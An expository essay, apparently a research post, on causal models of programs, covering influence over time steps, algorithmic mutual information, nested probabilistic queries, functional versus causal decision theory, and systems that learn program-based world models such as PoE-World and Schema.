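Two leaves can be correlated without either influencing the other, since setting a leaf to +1 changes no other leaf. X influences Y if changing X would change Y in some circumstances. Ibeling and Icard prove a result about influence that supports the idea of distance as a number of steps. They call a model local if each variable depends only on variables exactly one time step earlier. If X influences Y in such a model and Y is more than one step later, then X influences some variable between them that in turn influences Y. Applying this repeatedly gives a chain of influences from X to Y with one variable at every time step between them.

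Our chain is local, so the influence of the first bit on the last passes through all 1,022 bits in between. If we number the flips by time, the coin isn't local, because the bias at time 0 directly affects a flip at time 1,000. We can make it local by adding a copy of the bias at every moment:

```
bias[t] = bias[t-1]
flip[t] = +1 if random() < bias[t-1] else -1
```

Ibeling and Icard use chains of copies like this in one of their proofs. The first and thousandth flips are now about a thousand arrows apart instead of two, but their correlation is still 1/3. A long path weakens dependence only if some step along it copies inexactly.

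Ibeling and Icard also state that influence is transitive in local models, so if X influences Y and Y influences Z, then X influences Z. This is true for yes/no variables, which their axioms assume, but it can fail when variables have more values. Suppose a switch sets a heater to "off" or "low", and an alarm sounds only if the heater is on "high". The switch influences the heater, and the heater influences the alarm, but no setting of the switch sounds the alarm. A chain of influences from X to Z therefore shows how X could influence Z, but we still have to check that it does.

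### Labelling the copies with moves

A commenter suggested labelling the copies in Trace with the elements of a group, as a way to write repeated graphs. A group is a collection of moves that we can combine and undo. Each copy of the repeated part gets a place, and each arrow between copies is labelled with the move that leads from one place to the other. The distance between two copies is then a word length, the smallest number of basic moves needed to get from one to the other.

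In the chain, the basic moves are one place left and one place right. On the grid of the Game of Life, they are steps to the eight neighbouring cells. Two cells three columns and five rows apart are five moves apart, which is also the minimum number of time steps for one to affect the other. In the tree, the moves are "down to the left", "down to the right" and their reverses. Getting from the 512th leaf to the 513th takes 20 moves. We undo nine moves to the right and one to the left, then go down once to the right and nine times to the left. In these examples, word length matches the number of arrows or time steps, and we can calculate it from the two labels without drawing the graph.

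Word length depends on which moves we count as basic. If we allow jumps of ten places along the chain, copies that were 1,000 moves apart are 100 moves apart. But if the old and new lists of basic moves are both finite, each move on one list is a combination of a limited number of moves on the other, so changing the list changes distances by at most a fixed factor. With any such list, the distance between the ends of the row is proportional to the row's length in the chain and to the logarithm of that length in the tree.

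Word length may not match how closely two variables are related. If we label the coin's flips with whole numbers, the first and last are 1,023 moves apart, although they are as closely related as any other pair. Since the order of the flips makes no difference to the model, we could instead treat any swap of two flips as a basic move. Then every flip is one move from every other, which fits the constant correlation. But choosing these moves requires already knowing how the flips depend on one another.

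### Two instances of an unknown template

The bias is something like part of the program text, an unknown number in the template that produces each flip, and it has no position in the row. If we see the first flip come up heads, the probability of heads on any other flip rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because one instance is evidence about the template and therefore about the other instances. If somebody sets the first flip to heads by hand, the probability stays at 1/2, because the flips don't influence one another and a flip set by hand is not evidence about the bias.

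The same thing happens in any model whose code we don't fully know. Suppose the flip rate in our chain is either 1% or 19%, and we think the two equally likely. Before we see anything, the probability of a flip at step 500 is 10%. If we then see a flip at step 1, the higher rate becomes 95% likely, and the probability of a flip at step 500 rises to 18%. It would rise by the same amount at step 5 or step 5,000,000. If we knew the rate, seeing a flip at step 1 wouldn't change the probability of a flip at any other step.

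A causal graph with the known rate filled in has no path for this dependence. We can add one by making the rate a node with an arrow to every step, so that the flips at any two steps are two arrows apart. An ordinary unrolled graph lists what the template produces and treats the template as given. For someone still working out the template, instances that never interact may be close together.

We can learn more about a shared template from long records than from single values. Two flips share 0.08 bits of information, but the first thousand flips and the next thousand share about 3.9 bits, because a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias fairly precisely.

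These figures rely on a stated range of possible biases. With an unknown program there may be no obvious range, and we may have only one output from each instance. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, measure dependence between single objects by comparing descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Two strings share information if the shortest program for both is shorter than two separate ones:

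```
shared information = K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y)
```

This is algorithmic mutual information. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes that it is symmetric up to an additive constant. The constant may be larger than one bit, so the measure is useless for a single pair of flips.

Algorithmic mutual information handles shared code well when the records are long. Suppose two machines of the same unknown and complicated design each produce a long log. A joint description specifies the design only once, so the logs share roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the design. If we already have the design and each machine has its own noise, the logs share almost nothing. Janzing and Schölkopf prove a version of d-separation for such strings, in which separation in the graph implies no shared information. To apply this result to the two machines, we have to include the design as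 a node with an arrow to each log.

Their example is a pair of similar texts, where one author may have copied from the other or both from a third. They point out that shared passages are evidence of copying only if the passages aren't too easy to come up with. Two books that both print the first million digits of π have a lot of text in common but share little algorithmic information, since a short program produces all the digits. Conversely, a text and its encrypted version may pass every practical statistical test for being unrelated, but anyone who finds the key can see that one came from the other.

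Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Janzing and Schölkopf also discuss computable substitutes. Algorithmic mutual information is also symmetric, like other kinds of mutual information. If one of two texts was copied from the other, for example, their similarity doesn't show which came first. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that, because of this symmetry, Janzing and Schölkopf's Markov condition can't by itself distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences.

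### Rewriting the program

As with the interfaces of classes, a distance is suspect if it changes whenever a programmer tidies up the code. The number of calls does change, as the two ways of writing the chain show. The number of arrows stays the same when we replace loops with recursion, but it can change when we choose different variables to list. If we drop every second bit from the chain, each remaining bit copies the one before it with a flip rate of 18%. Every path between the remaining bits is half as long, but their correlations are unchanged.

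We can correct for this by setting each arrow's length to the negative logarithm of the correlation between the variables it connects, so noisier arrows are longer. In all three programs, correlations multiply along a path, so these lengths add. Each arrow in the chain has length −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. When we drop a bit, the new arrow has length 0.45, the sum of the two it replaces. Two flips of the coin are 1.1 apart. This distance depends only on the correlation between the two variables, so it stays the same however we rewrite the program, as long as the probabilities don't change.

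However, a rewriting can preserve every probability and still change what causes what. For example, an urn contains one red and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The sequence of colours has exactly the same probabilities as our coin's sequence of heads and tails, so the correlation between any two draws is also 1/3, and mutual information can't be used to distinguish the urn from the coin. But the urn has no hidden bias, and each draw is a direct cause of all later ones. If somebody forces the first draw to be red, the probability of red on the thousandth draw rises to 2/3, whereas forcing the coin's first flip doesn't affect later flips.

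Ibeling and Icard's definitions separate these cases. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same values when nobody intervenes, and equivalent if they give the same values under every computable intervention. If we extend these definitions to programs with chance, the coin and the urn are only weakly equivalent. Full equivalence requires the same direct causes among the listed variables, because Icard defines direct causation by interventions. The number of arrows therefore stays the same under full equivalence if we keep the list of variables, and mutual information stays the same under either kind of equivalence.

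A distance based on information can also miss a strong and immediate effect. Suppose the inputs of Wentworth's XOR gate are independent fair bits and the gate works perfectly. Changing one input always changes the output, but the output shares no information with either input taken separately. Measured by that mutual information alone, the output is as far from each input as from a gate on another chip. Once we know one input, the output and the other input share a full bit.

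Mutual information also depends on which variables we choose. We can describe a run of the chain by its first bit and whether a flip occurred at each step. These 1,024 entries determine every bit in the row. If the flip rate is known, the entries are all independent, so any two of them have zero mutual information, however far apart they are in the chain.

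## Agents as subroutines: nested models and copies

Two flips of a coin with an unknown bias are evidence about each other because one template produces both. Decisions are evidence about each other for the same reason when the template is an agent. A program reuses an agent when other agents run a model of it to predict what it will do, or when several machines run its code. We have to decide how deep the calls should go for models of other agents, and whether a choice sets the result of one call or all of them for copies.

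### A query inside a query

In Church, a query runs a model, keeps only the runs that meet a condition, and returns the answer to a question about them. A query is an ordinary function, so one query can contain another. *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses nested queries to model people who think about other people's thinking, with one person's inference as a subroutine in another's.

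*Inference about inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on Church, gives a simple case. Sally stands at a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time. Button b gives each half the time. The inner query models Sally's choice. It starts with both buttons equally likely and keeps the runs in which she gets what she wants. If she wants a cookie, she presses b with probability 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or 5/6. If she wants a bagel, she presses b with probability 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or 5/14. The outer query models an observer who starts out thinking she is equally likely to want either, then sees her press b. The observer should assign a 70% probability to her wanting a cookie, even though b is just as likely to give a bagel.

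Merging the two queries gives a different answer. If a single query keeps the runs in which Sally presses button b and gets what she wants, a cookie and a bagel remain equally likely as her goal. The nested version gives a 70% chance that she wants a cookie, because the inner query compares the two buttons separately for each goal, and button a would have been better for getting a bagel.

### Two friends and two bars

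The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet in New York if they couldn't communicate, and most of them chose Grand Central Station at noon. Stuhlmüller and Goodman turned this kind of problem into a small game. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet, and each favours the first of two bars with probability 0.55:

```
def bar(level):
    choice = "first" if flip(0.55) else "second"
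    if level > 0:
        condition(choice == bar(level - 1))
    return choice
```

Each call is a separate query, and `condition` discards the runs in which the two choices differ. At level 0, Alice follows her own taste. At level 1, she imagines Bob following his own taste and conditions on making the same choice. At level 2, she imagines a Bob who imagines her following her taste and conditions on matching her, and she then conditions on matching him.

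If p is the probability of the first bar at one level, the probability at the next is:

```
next p = 0.55 × p / (0.55 × p + 0.45 × (1 - p))
```

The odds of choosing the first bar therefore grow by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, at every level. The probability rises from 0.55 at level 0 to 0.60 at level 1, 0.65 at level 2 and 0.90 at level 10. If Alice and Bob both reason at the same level, they meet 50.5% of the time at level 0, 54% at level 2 and 82% at level 10. If they had no initial preference, the odds would stay even at every level.

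The rise is slow because the agents pick a bar at random with the probabilities that the query gives, not because of the nesting. If Alice instead maximised her chance of meeting Bob, she would go to the first bar as soon as she thought him slightly more likely to be there. If Bob did the same, they would always meet after one level of reasoning.

### Recursion with no bottom

Without the line that stops at level 0, `bar` calls itself forever. We can still read it as an equation and solve for probabilities that stay the same at every level. Multiplying the odds by 11/9 leaves them unchanged only if they are zero or infinite, so there are two solutions: everybody always goes to the first bar, or everybody always goes to the second. Both are stable conventions, and the base case determines which one the recursion approaches. Any starting point that gives the first bar some chance leads towards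 the first solution.

A program can also stop at random, without a counter. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, a blog post about POPACheck, a tool for checking probabilistic programs, Alice always thinks about Bob, but Bob thinks about Alice with probability only 0.2, so the chain of calls ends with probability one. POPACheck finds that Alice chooses the favoured café with probability 0.61. She meets Bob with probability 0.514, barely more than the 0.505 if neither thought about the other. Alice's query assumes that they agree, so her confidence is a poor guide to how often they do.

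### What nesting costs

The simplest way to run `bar` is to try again whenever the choices differ. Each try calls the level below, which may also need several tries. On average, one call at level 10 leads to about 650 calls at level 0, and one at level 20 to about 280,000. If we calculate the probabilities at each level once and store them, as Pfeffer's IBAL does, level 20 takes 20 steps. But the stored tables grow with the number of things an agent might know or say. If a speaker can be in any of 1,000 situations and choose any of 1,000 sentences, each level needs a table with a million entries.

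Sampling can also give wrong answers. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) shows that nested queries can express models that other queries cannot, including agents who reason about other agents. It also shows that the systems of the time handled nested queries in ways that gave inconsistent estimates, which may not approach the right answer as the number of samples grows. For example, suppose an outer query needs the square of a probability whose true value is 0.5, and the inner query estimates that probability from ten samples. The squared estimate averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. Averaging over a million runs of the outer query gives a result very close to 0.275. To get closer to 0.25, we have to increase the number of inner samples too.

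### How many levels?

In the meeting game, extra levels strengthen a preference that was already there. In other cases they reverse the conclusion. The textbook describes a teacher who wants a learner to know which of two dice she has drawn, and can only show one side of it:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die A | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Die B | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The teacher shows green. A learner who assumes that she simply rolled the die gives B a probability of 60%. A learner who assumes that she chose the side to be helpful gives B only about 42%, because she could have shown red, which would have ruled out A. With one more level of this reasoning, B falls to 36%. The number of levels is therefore part of the hypothesis about the people involved, not a technical setting. In experiments the textbook reports, people reasoned like the second learner only when they thought a helpful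 teacher had picked the examples.

People do not seem to nest beliefs very deeply. *Theory of mind in the Mod game* cites evidence that they can use beliefs about beliefs in strategic games, but cannot explicitly carry out the infinite recursion that common knowledge requires. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, argue that groups need common knowledge to coordinate safely and otherwise have to rely on shared knowledge of limited depth, though people tend to act as if they had common knowledge.

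This makes it doubtful that the meeting game explains how Schelling's students chose. Two levels of reasoning turn a 55% preference into a 54% chance of meeting, which is far from a majority choosing the same station and the same hour. Either the students already had a much stronger preference for Grand Central, or they did not reason level by level.

### Bob and Alice's idea of Bob

A nested model contains several copies of Bob: the real one, who goes to a bar, and those that exist only in an agent's reasoning. Interventions must distinguish between these copies. Suppose Alice and Bob have separate templates and Alice reasons at level 1. If we force the real Bob to go to the second bar, Alice still chooses the first with probability 0.60, because she reasons about Bob through a separate call that the intervention doesn't change. If we edit Bob's template so that he favours the second bar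 with probability 0.55, the probability that Alice chooses the first bar falls to 0.50.

The edit is correct only if Alice hears about Bob's new taste. If she doesn't, her model of him needs its own template with the old numbers. Sharing a template means that Alice understands Bob correctly even after he changes, so modeling a false belief requires a separate copy.

### One program, two prisoners

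When two machines run the same code, both calls lead to real actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Here both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let both players be runs of one program that gets the same input:

```
mine   = choose(dilemma)
theirs = choose(dilemma)
```

If we change only the first call, defecting gives 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If we change the definition of `choose`, both players change together, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1. These are the same two interventions as for f(3) in the Fibonacci program, but here the program itself has to choose, and the better action depends on which intervention it models its choice as.

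Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. The machines may be unconnected, so `mine` doesn't cause `theirs`, and the theory recommends defecting. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The function has the same output wherever it runs, so the agent should cooperate. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls the relation between implementations of one function subjunctive dependence. It resembles memoization, where all the calls read one stored result, except that no such store physically exists.

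The calls can also happen at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player can take the closed box alone or add an open one with a thousand dollars. If the predictor made her prediction by running the player's own code, the program is:

```
prediction = choose(boxes)
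closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
decision   = choose(boxes)
```

Changing the last line from "one" to "both" earns an extra $1,000, but making the same change in the definition loses $999,000. Under functional decision theory, the player should therefore take one box, even though the money was in place before the player arrived.

### In defence of defecting

The causal theorist's answer is more defensible than its low score suggests. If an experimenter flips one machine's output from "cooperate" to "defect", the other machine will still cooperate, and the first player will earn 3. Any ordinary do() on one player's choice gives the same result. Getting the result that functional decision theory considers requires changing the file before the machines load it, and causal decision theory agrees with functional decision theory about that case. A programmer who writes `choose`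 causes both outputs, so one who wants the players to do well should make them cooperate.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, builds on this difference by suggesting that causal decision theory be applied to dispositions as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even when a cooperative disposition is the right one to have, for instance because other people can detect it. On this view, the functional theorist has a good answer to the question of what kind of agent to build, but mistakes it for an answer to the question of what to do.

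MacAskill also describes a case where a definition that is good overall is terrible for one of its instances. A player must take the Left box or pay $100 to take the Right one. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the player would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory still recommends Left, because players whose `choose` returns "Left" almost always find no bomb and save $100, even though the player who has read this note will burn to death.

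Abram Demski, replying below MacAskill's post, compares this to a gambler who regrets a very good bet because it happened to lose. The policy is the best one given the probabilities stated in the problem. Demski also argues that causal decision theory is unstable. If its followers could choose a procedure for future problems, they would often switch to functional decision theory, whereas followers of functional decision theory would keep it. Another reader points out that the case doesn't specify whether the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb. If it didn't, the simulation and the player had different inputs, and `choose` could return "Left" for one and "Right" for the other.

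The two sides agree about what each intervention would do but disagree about whether deciding is more like setting the result of one call or writing the function. A machine could not easily settle this from its own experience. Demski asks what a robot would learn from playing many rounds against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot cooperates, so does the simulation, and the robot may find it easier to conclude that it controls its copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. To discover the separation, it would need something that disturbs only one of the computers, such as a separate source of random numbers.

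Philosophers still disagree about functional decision theory. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's paper, while another journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper after a round of revisions. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the rejected paper, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the theory is wrong.

### A box around both copies

Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* tries to reach the functional theorist's conclusion without asking what an agent should do. Calling running code an "agent" is an abstraction that replaces loops, tests and stored values with the single statement that the output maximises some objective given the input. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction is valid if the details it leaves out of one part give no further information about other parts. For example, astronomers can treat two distant stars as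 points because, once they know the masses, positions and motions, what happens inside one star is irrelevant to the other.

Two runs of the same code fail this test. If we see that one machine always examines "cooperate" before "defect", we know that the other does too, although a description of each as a maximiser doesn't mention the order. In Wentworth's terms, a box around one machine leaks, but a box around both machines and their source code doesn't, because it contains all the shared details. If this larger system counts as one agent, it chooses both outputs.

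Wentworth himself lists serious problems with the idea. The payoffs depend only on what the machines return, so it is unclear why anyone should care that their internal details are correlated. He suggests that an agent has to treat its own future output as unknown, which would make these details informative about the other machine's output, but he isn't satisfied with this answer. His starting assumption that both agents know the whole set-up raises a related difficulty. An agent that knows the source code can learn about the second machine by looking inside the first only if it hasn't worked out what the code does. Otherwise, a box around one machine is valid again.

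The larger box also doesn't imply that defectors should cooperate. Two copies of a program that always defects get 1 each when they could have had 2, so they don't maximise their joint payoff and the abstraction doesn't fit them. Wentworth accepts this and sees it as an advantage. We ask in which situations a program can correctly be described as maximising a given objective, rather than whether it acts optimally.

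The approach also explains why copies might benefit from acting at random. Suppose two identical robots meet in a corridor and must step to different sides to pass. If their code is deterministic and both see the same thing, they block each other every time, but if each flips its own coin, they pass half the time. Separate coins make some of what happens in one robot independent of the other, as a box around a single robot requires.

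### Two calculators

All this assumes we can tell when two machines run the same function. MacAskill doubts there is a fact about it. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and no sign whenever the first does. For 3 + 4, they show 7 and −7. The foreign calculator computes something different if its minus sign means what ours does, but it does the same sum in another notation if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign. The physical processes are the same on both readings, so whether the calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. Whether a player and the predictor who simulates her run the same algorithm would also depend on interpretation.

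One reply in the discussion is that the calculators are isomorphic and that this is enough. Two machines are isomorphic if a fixed translation turns the behaviour of one into that of the other. If a player's simulation answers in French, she should compare the case where she answers "one box" and the simulation answers "une boîte" with the case where they answer "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". Differences in the machines' weight or speed matter only if the problem depends on them.

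Suppose the second machine in the dilemma runs `choose` and then swaps the two words before printing. If the rules of the game treat a printed "defect" from that machine as cooperation, the swap is only notation, and changing `choose` still gives the first player 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the rules take the word at face value, the machines always do opposite things, so the first player gets 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. We can tell which case applies from the effects of the printed word, without deciding whether the two algorithms are really the same.

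MacAskill's second argument is harder to answer. Most accounts of when a physical process carries out a computation rely on a mapping between physical states and steps of the computation, and there are a great many such mappings. Under one of them, part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that this part of the economy changes with its decision. Demski agrees that a good account must not have this result and that nobody has such an account yet. He thinks we need one anyway, for example to say which physical systems have minds.

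We can identify copies by their shared text. If somebody edits the file that both machines load, both machines change and the economy doesn't, whatever mapping we choose. But this works only for machines with a common origin. Two firms could independently write programs that always return the same answers, and editing one firm's file wouldn't change the other's. A theory about templates therefore doesn't link the two programs, although a theory about mathematical functions does. In his post, Wentworth defers to Demski's argument that what matters is whether two agents behave alike for a reason, which would exclude pure coincidence.

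We also can't get the answer from a model alone. A program that defines `choose` once and one that defines two functions with the same text behave differently only when somebody edits a definition, and we have to know where the machines got their code to tell which program is right.

An agent may be unsure about this. Let s be the probability that the other player's choice depends on the same function as its own. If it counts such dependence as functional decision theory does, cooperating is better than defecting by:

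```
s × (2 - 1) + (1 - s) × (-1) = 2s - 1
```

So it should cooperate if s is above one half. This bears on MacAskill's complaint that the theory makes implausible jumps, because a slight change in how a predictor works could switch the theory's advice. In the dilemma, the advice switches where both options have equal expected payoffs, as it does in any theory that compares expected payoffs. But the formula only makes sense if s is the probability of some fact. Whether two agents share a file is a matter of fact, but it is disputed whether the same is true of sharing mathematics.

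### Where a copied agent ends

If an agent is an instance, each copy has its own boundary. A copy's interface consists of the input it receives and the choice it returns. For anyone who doesn't already know the copy's code, the interface also includes that code.

If an agent is a template, its boundary includes every place where the code runs. In the dilemma, those places are two regions in different countries. In Newcomb's problem, they include a computation that the predictor finished before the player arrived. A search for a connected region that persists over time would not find such an agent. The agent also gains or loses a part whenever somebody starts or deletes a copy, even though the other copies don't change.

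Which of these boundaries we need depends on what we want to predict. Cutting the power to one machine stops one instance, while a software update changes them all. Boundaries around templates can also overlap. If Alice predicts Bob by running his actual code, one of Bob's instances is inside Alice. That instance has its own small boundary, and everything it perceives comes from her. The boundary around Bob's template includes both that instance and the one in his own head, so it overlaps with Alice's.

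## Learning a recursive causal model from data

Somebody has written the program for every model so far, but an agent that learns about its world has to find the program itself. Wentworth's preference for causal graphs with reused subcircuits amounts to a prior, which assigns a probability to every graph before any data arrive. He left open how a learner with this prior would behave, whether a computer could run such a learner, and what data it would need.

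### The price of a repeated part

A learner needs much less evidence to find Wentworth's 32-digit adder if it can reuse parts. Suppose a description of n bits has prior probability 2^(−n), so that a learner needs about n bits of evidence to settle on it. Suppose also that each line of a template takes 8 bits: two to choose a part and three to choose each of its two inputs. The four lines for XOR and the five for the adder then take 72 bits, and a rule for chaining 32 adders might take another 20. A flat list has to specify two inputs for each of 352 gates, chosen from 417 wires at 9 bits per choice, for a total of 6,336 bits. A learner that can reuse parts therefore needs about 92 bits of evidence, compared with over 6,000 for one that can't.

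Ordinary methods for learning causal graphs do not pool data across repeated parts, so they waste evidence. Suppose every gate errs 1% of the time and we record the values on all the wires during 100 additions. A method that treats each gate separately has 100 observations per gate, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point, too large to distinguish a 1% error rate from zero. If the gates share a template, pooling their data gives 35,200 observations of the same error rate and reduces the standard error to 0.05 points.

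The prior gives low probability to isolated exceptions. If one gate inside one XOR differs from the others, a general program can describe it with one short extra line. A learner restricted to repeated subcircuits has to define a second XOR, a second adder that contains it, and a chain whose repetition is interrupted by that adder. The prior is therefore better suited to laws of physics than to chips with isolated damage.

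Whether a computer can run the learner depends on which self-calls the descriptions may contain. Without self-calls, every description expands into a finite graph, so the learner can go through the descriptions from the shortest up and calculate the probability of the data under each one. The list never ends, but the total prior probability of the remaining descriptions can be calculated, so the learner can stop at any desired accuracy. With unrestricted self-calls, it can't always calculate the probability of the data, because exact inference in recursive models is undecidable. Solomonoff induction has the same problem. A compromise is to allow only self-calls that count down to zero, as in the factorial, because those always stop. Even then, there are about 5 × 10^27 descriptions of 92 bits, far too many to try.

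### Opening the case

Solomonoff induction uses only a system's outputs. Wentworth's example is a program on a server that answers requests over the internet. One can learn to predict the answers, but one can also open the server and measure voltages with an oscilloscope. A few readings may rule out many programs. If a machine is computing the factorial of 5, a single reading of 20 shows that it uses a running product rather than recursion. No number of outputs could show this, because both methods give the same answers.

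Internal readings can also shorten the search. A learner that only checks whether complete sums are right has to search for the XOR, the adder and the chain together, among up to 2^92 combinations. If it also has the inputs and outputs of one XOR, it can find those four lines among 2^32 candidates, then the adder's five lines among 2^40, and then the chain among 2^20. The numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying, for a total of about a trillion. However, this requires knowing some of the boundaries in advance, such as which wires enter and leave an XOR.

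### Forty simulated students

The prototype by Witty and colleagues combines observations with experiments to find out whether a student's belief in her own ability affects her success. It works as follows:

1. A generating program draws five numbers, such as the average skill and the strength of each influence, and flips a fair coin to decide whether belief affects success. It then writes the source code of a causal model with these choices filled in. This defines the prior.
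2. Edits to this code represent the pill, the encouragement and the skills test. Each edited program gives the probability of that experiment's results.
3. A search keeps a population of candidate programs. As data arrive, it gives more weight to candidates that fit, replaces poor ones with copies of better ones, and makes small random changes.

The search looks for programs with a high value of this product:

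```
P(program | all data)
  ∝ P(program)
    × P(students left alone | program)
    × P(students given the pill | program with belief fixed)
    × P(encouraged students | program with belief raised)
    × P(tested students | program with the test's changes)
```

Witty and colleagues generated data from a program in which belief does affect success, with ten students in each of the four conditions. Using only the students who received no intervention, the learner assigned a low probability to the arrow from belief to success. Belief follows skill closely, so a model with skill alone can explain these data with one fewer parameter. The arrow became more probable as the experimental results were added. The preference for simple models thus favored the wrong model until interventions corrected it, and Wentworth's prior would carry the same risk.

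The demonstration uses one simulated data set and only two possible graphs. The causal models contain no functions, so the learner has no parts to reuse.

### When a subroutine pays for itself

Library learning finds reusable parts in a collection of programs that solve different tasks. The learner looks for fragments that recur and turns a fragment into a subroutine if this makes the whole collection shorter. Writing out a fragment of k lines m times takes m × k lines, while a subroutine takes k lines plus m calls. XOR has four lines, so making it a subroutine takes five lines instead of four if it occurs once, but six instead of eight if it occurs twice.

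The gain grows with the number of tasks. A full adder takes 11 NAND gates. A circuit that checks whether an eight-digit binary number has an odd number of ones takes seven XORs, or 28 NAND gates. Written entirely in NAND gates, the two circuits take 39 lines, but with XOR in the library they take 16. The second circuit also becomes easier to find, because the learner searches for a program of seven lines instead of 28.

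Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, mentions two systems that build libraries of program fragments. DreamCoder (2020) learns solutions together with reusable abstractions, and LILO (2023) adds a language model to guide the search for programs. A fragment enters such a library because it saves space, so it may not correspond to a mechanism in the world.

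### Hundreds of small programs for an Atari game

More recent systems use language models to write the program. One of them, WorldCoder, writes a single Python program and repairs it when it contradicts the data. This becomes harder as the world gets more complicated. According to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters fails to write such a program when the world has more than about eight interacting rules.

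Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, divided the problem up. From less than a minute of play, a language model writes hundreds of short programs, each containing one rule, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system multiplies their predictions, with a learned weight θ for each:

```
P(next value) ∝ p1(next value)^θ1 × p2(next value)^θ2 × ...
```

A program that makes no prediction about a value gives every possibility the same probability, so it doesn't affect the product. The system deletes programs whose weights fall close to zero.

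In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. A planner using PoE-World's learned model reached the key in five of nine attempts, although the player in the demonstration never did. The same planner never reached it with WorldCoder's model, and neither did PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, after 20 million steps. In Pong, where the first side to 21 points wins, the PoE-World planner lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder and 21 for PPO after 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, PPO won by 17.

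The rules in PoE-World are reusable because each applies to every object of a given type. They still worked after the researchers rearranged the platforms in Montezuma's Revenge and put three balls and three opponents into Pong. This reuse is the kind of repetition that plates and time slices provide, rather than recursion, because the rules don't call themselves. The planner tests the model under one kind of intervention, since it sets the player's action from outside. The researchers also changed the level layouts, but they didn't change a rule and check whether the model could predict the result.

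In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each rule a condition that must hold for the rule to make predictions, much like the labelled arrows of Milch and colleagues. Their system learns from a single episode of a survival game in which zombies move partly at random. In the main test, it had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, all but one of which broke some rule of the game. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it used PoE-World's method of fitting the weights and 8.5% for a random model. It also identified the better of two plans in all three scenarios tested, which guessing would achieve one time in eight.

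Both systems model the player as an object in the world, but they don't model the process that chooses the player's actions, which they take as inputs. If a character in the game predicted the player's moves by running a copy of the planner, neither model would include the planning procedure that the character and the player share. Both models describe the agent's body without representing the agent as embedded in the world.

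### A new program for every story

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used a language model to write a separate probabilistic program for each of a series of short stories about sports tournaments. In simplified notation, a typical program contains:

```
strength = mem(athlete        -> random draw)
effort   = mem(athlete, match -> random draw)
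pull     = mem(athlete, match -> strength(athlete) × effort(athlete, match))
```

The arguments determine what the model shares. An athlete keeps the same strength throughout the tournament but makes a new effort in every match. One unexpected defeat may therefore indicate a lack of effort without greatly changing the athlete's estimated strength.

Wong and colleagues ran three experiments with 78, 80 and 20 participants, who read the stories and estimated the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and the results of new matches. The programs' answers were generally closer to people's than those of the same language model answering directly or reasoning in words. The difference was largest when the stories included unexpected details contributed by other people, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. For the biathlon, the programs and the language model did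 about equally well. These comparisons measure agreement with people, who may be wrong. They also don't test do(), because all the questions are about what to infer from evidence.

The programs reuse functions for every athlete and match, but the language model had trouble inventing functions that its examples didn't contain. For instance, it couldn't properly represent a fast athlete slowed by an ankle injury in the fourth match until the researchers supplied an example that ordered events in time. Wong and colleagues suggest that future systems should add successful concepts to their modelling language, as DreamCoder does. The athletes have strength and effort but don't plan, so these programs contain no agents in the sense of a reused decision procedure.

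### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program of each game while playing it. Their software replays all past moves through the program and reports any wrong predictions. The model can then use the program to search for a plan, which the software carries out one move at a time, stopping at the first wrong prediction.

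The score combines the levels completed with the number of moves, relative to people playing for the first time. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this software and 58.7% in its usual coding environment. Zeng and colleagues also tested parts of the method with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most moves. Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full method, 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of in a program, and 62.3% without the replay check.

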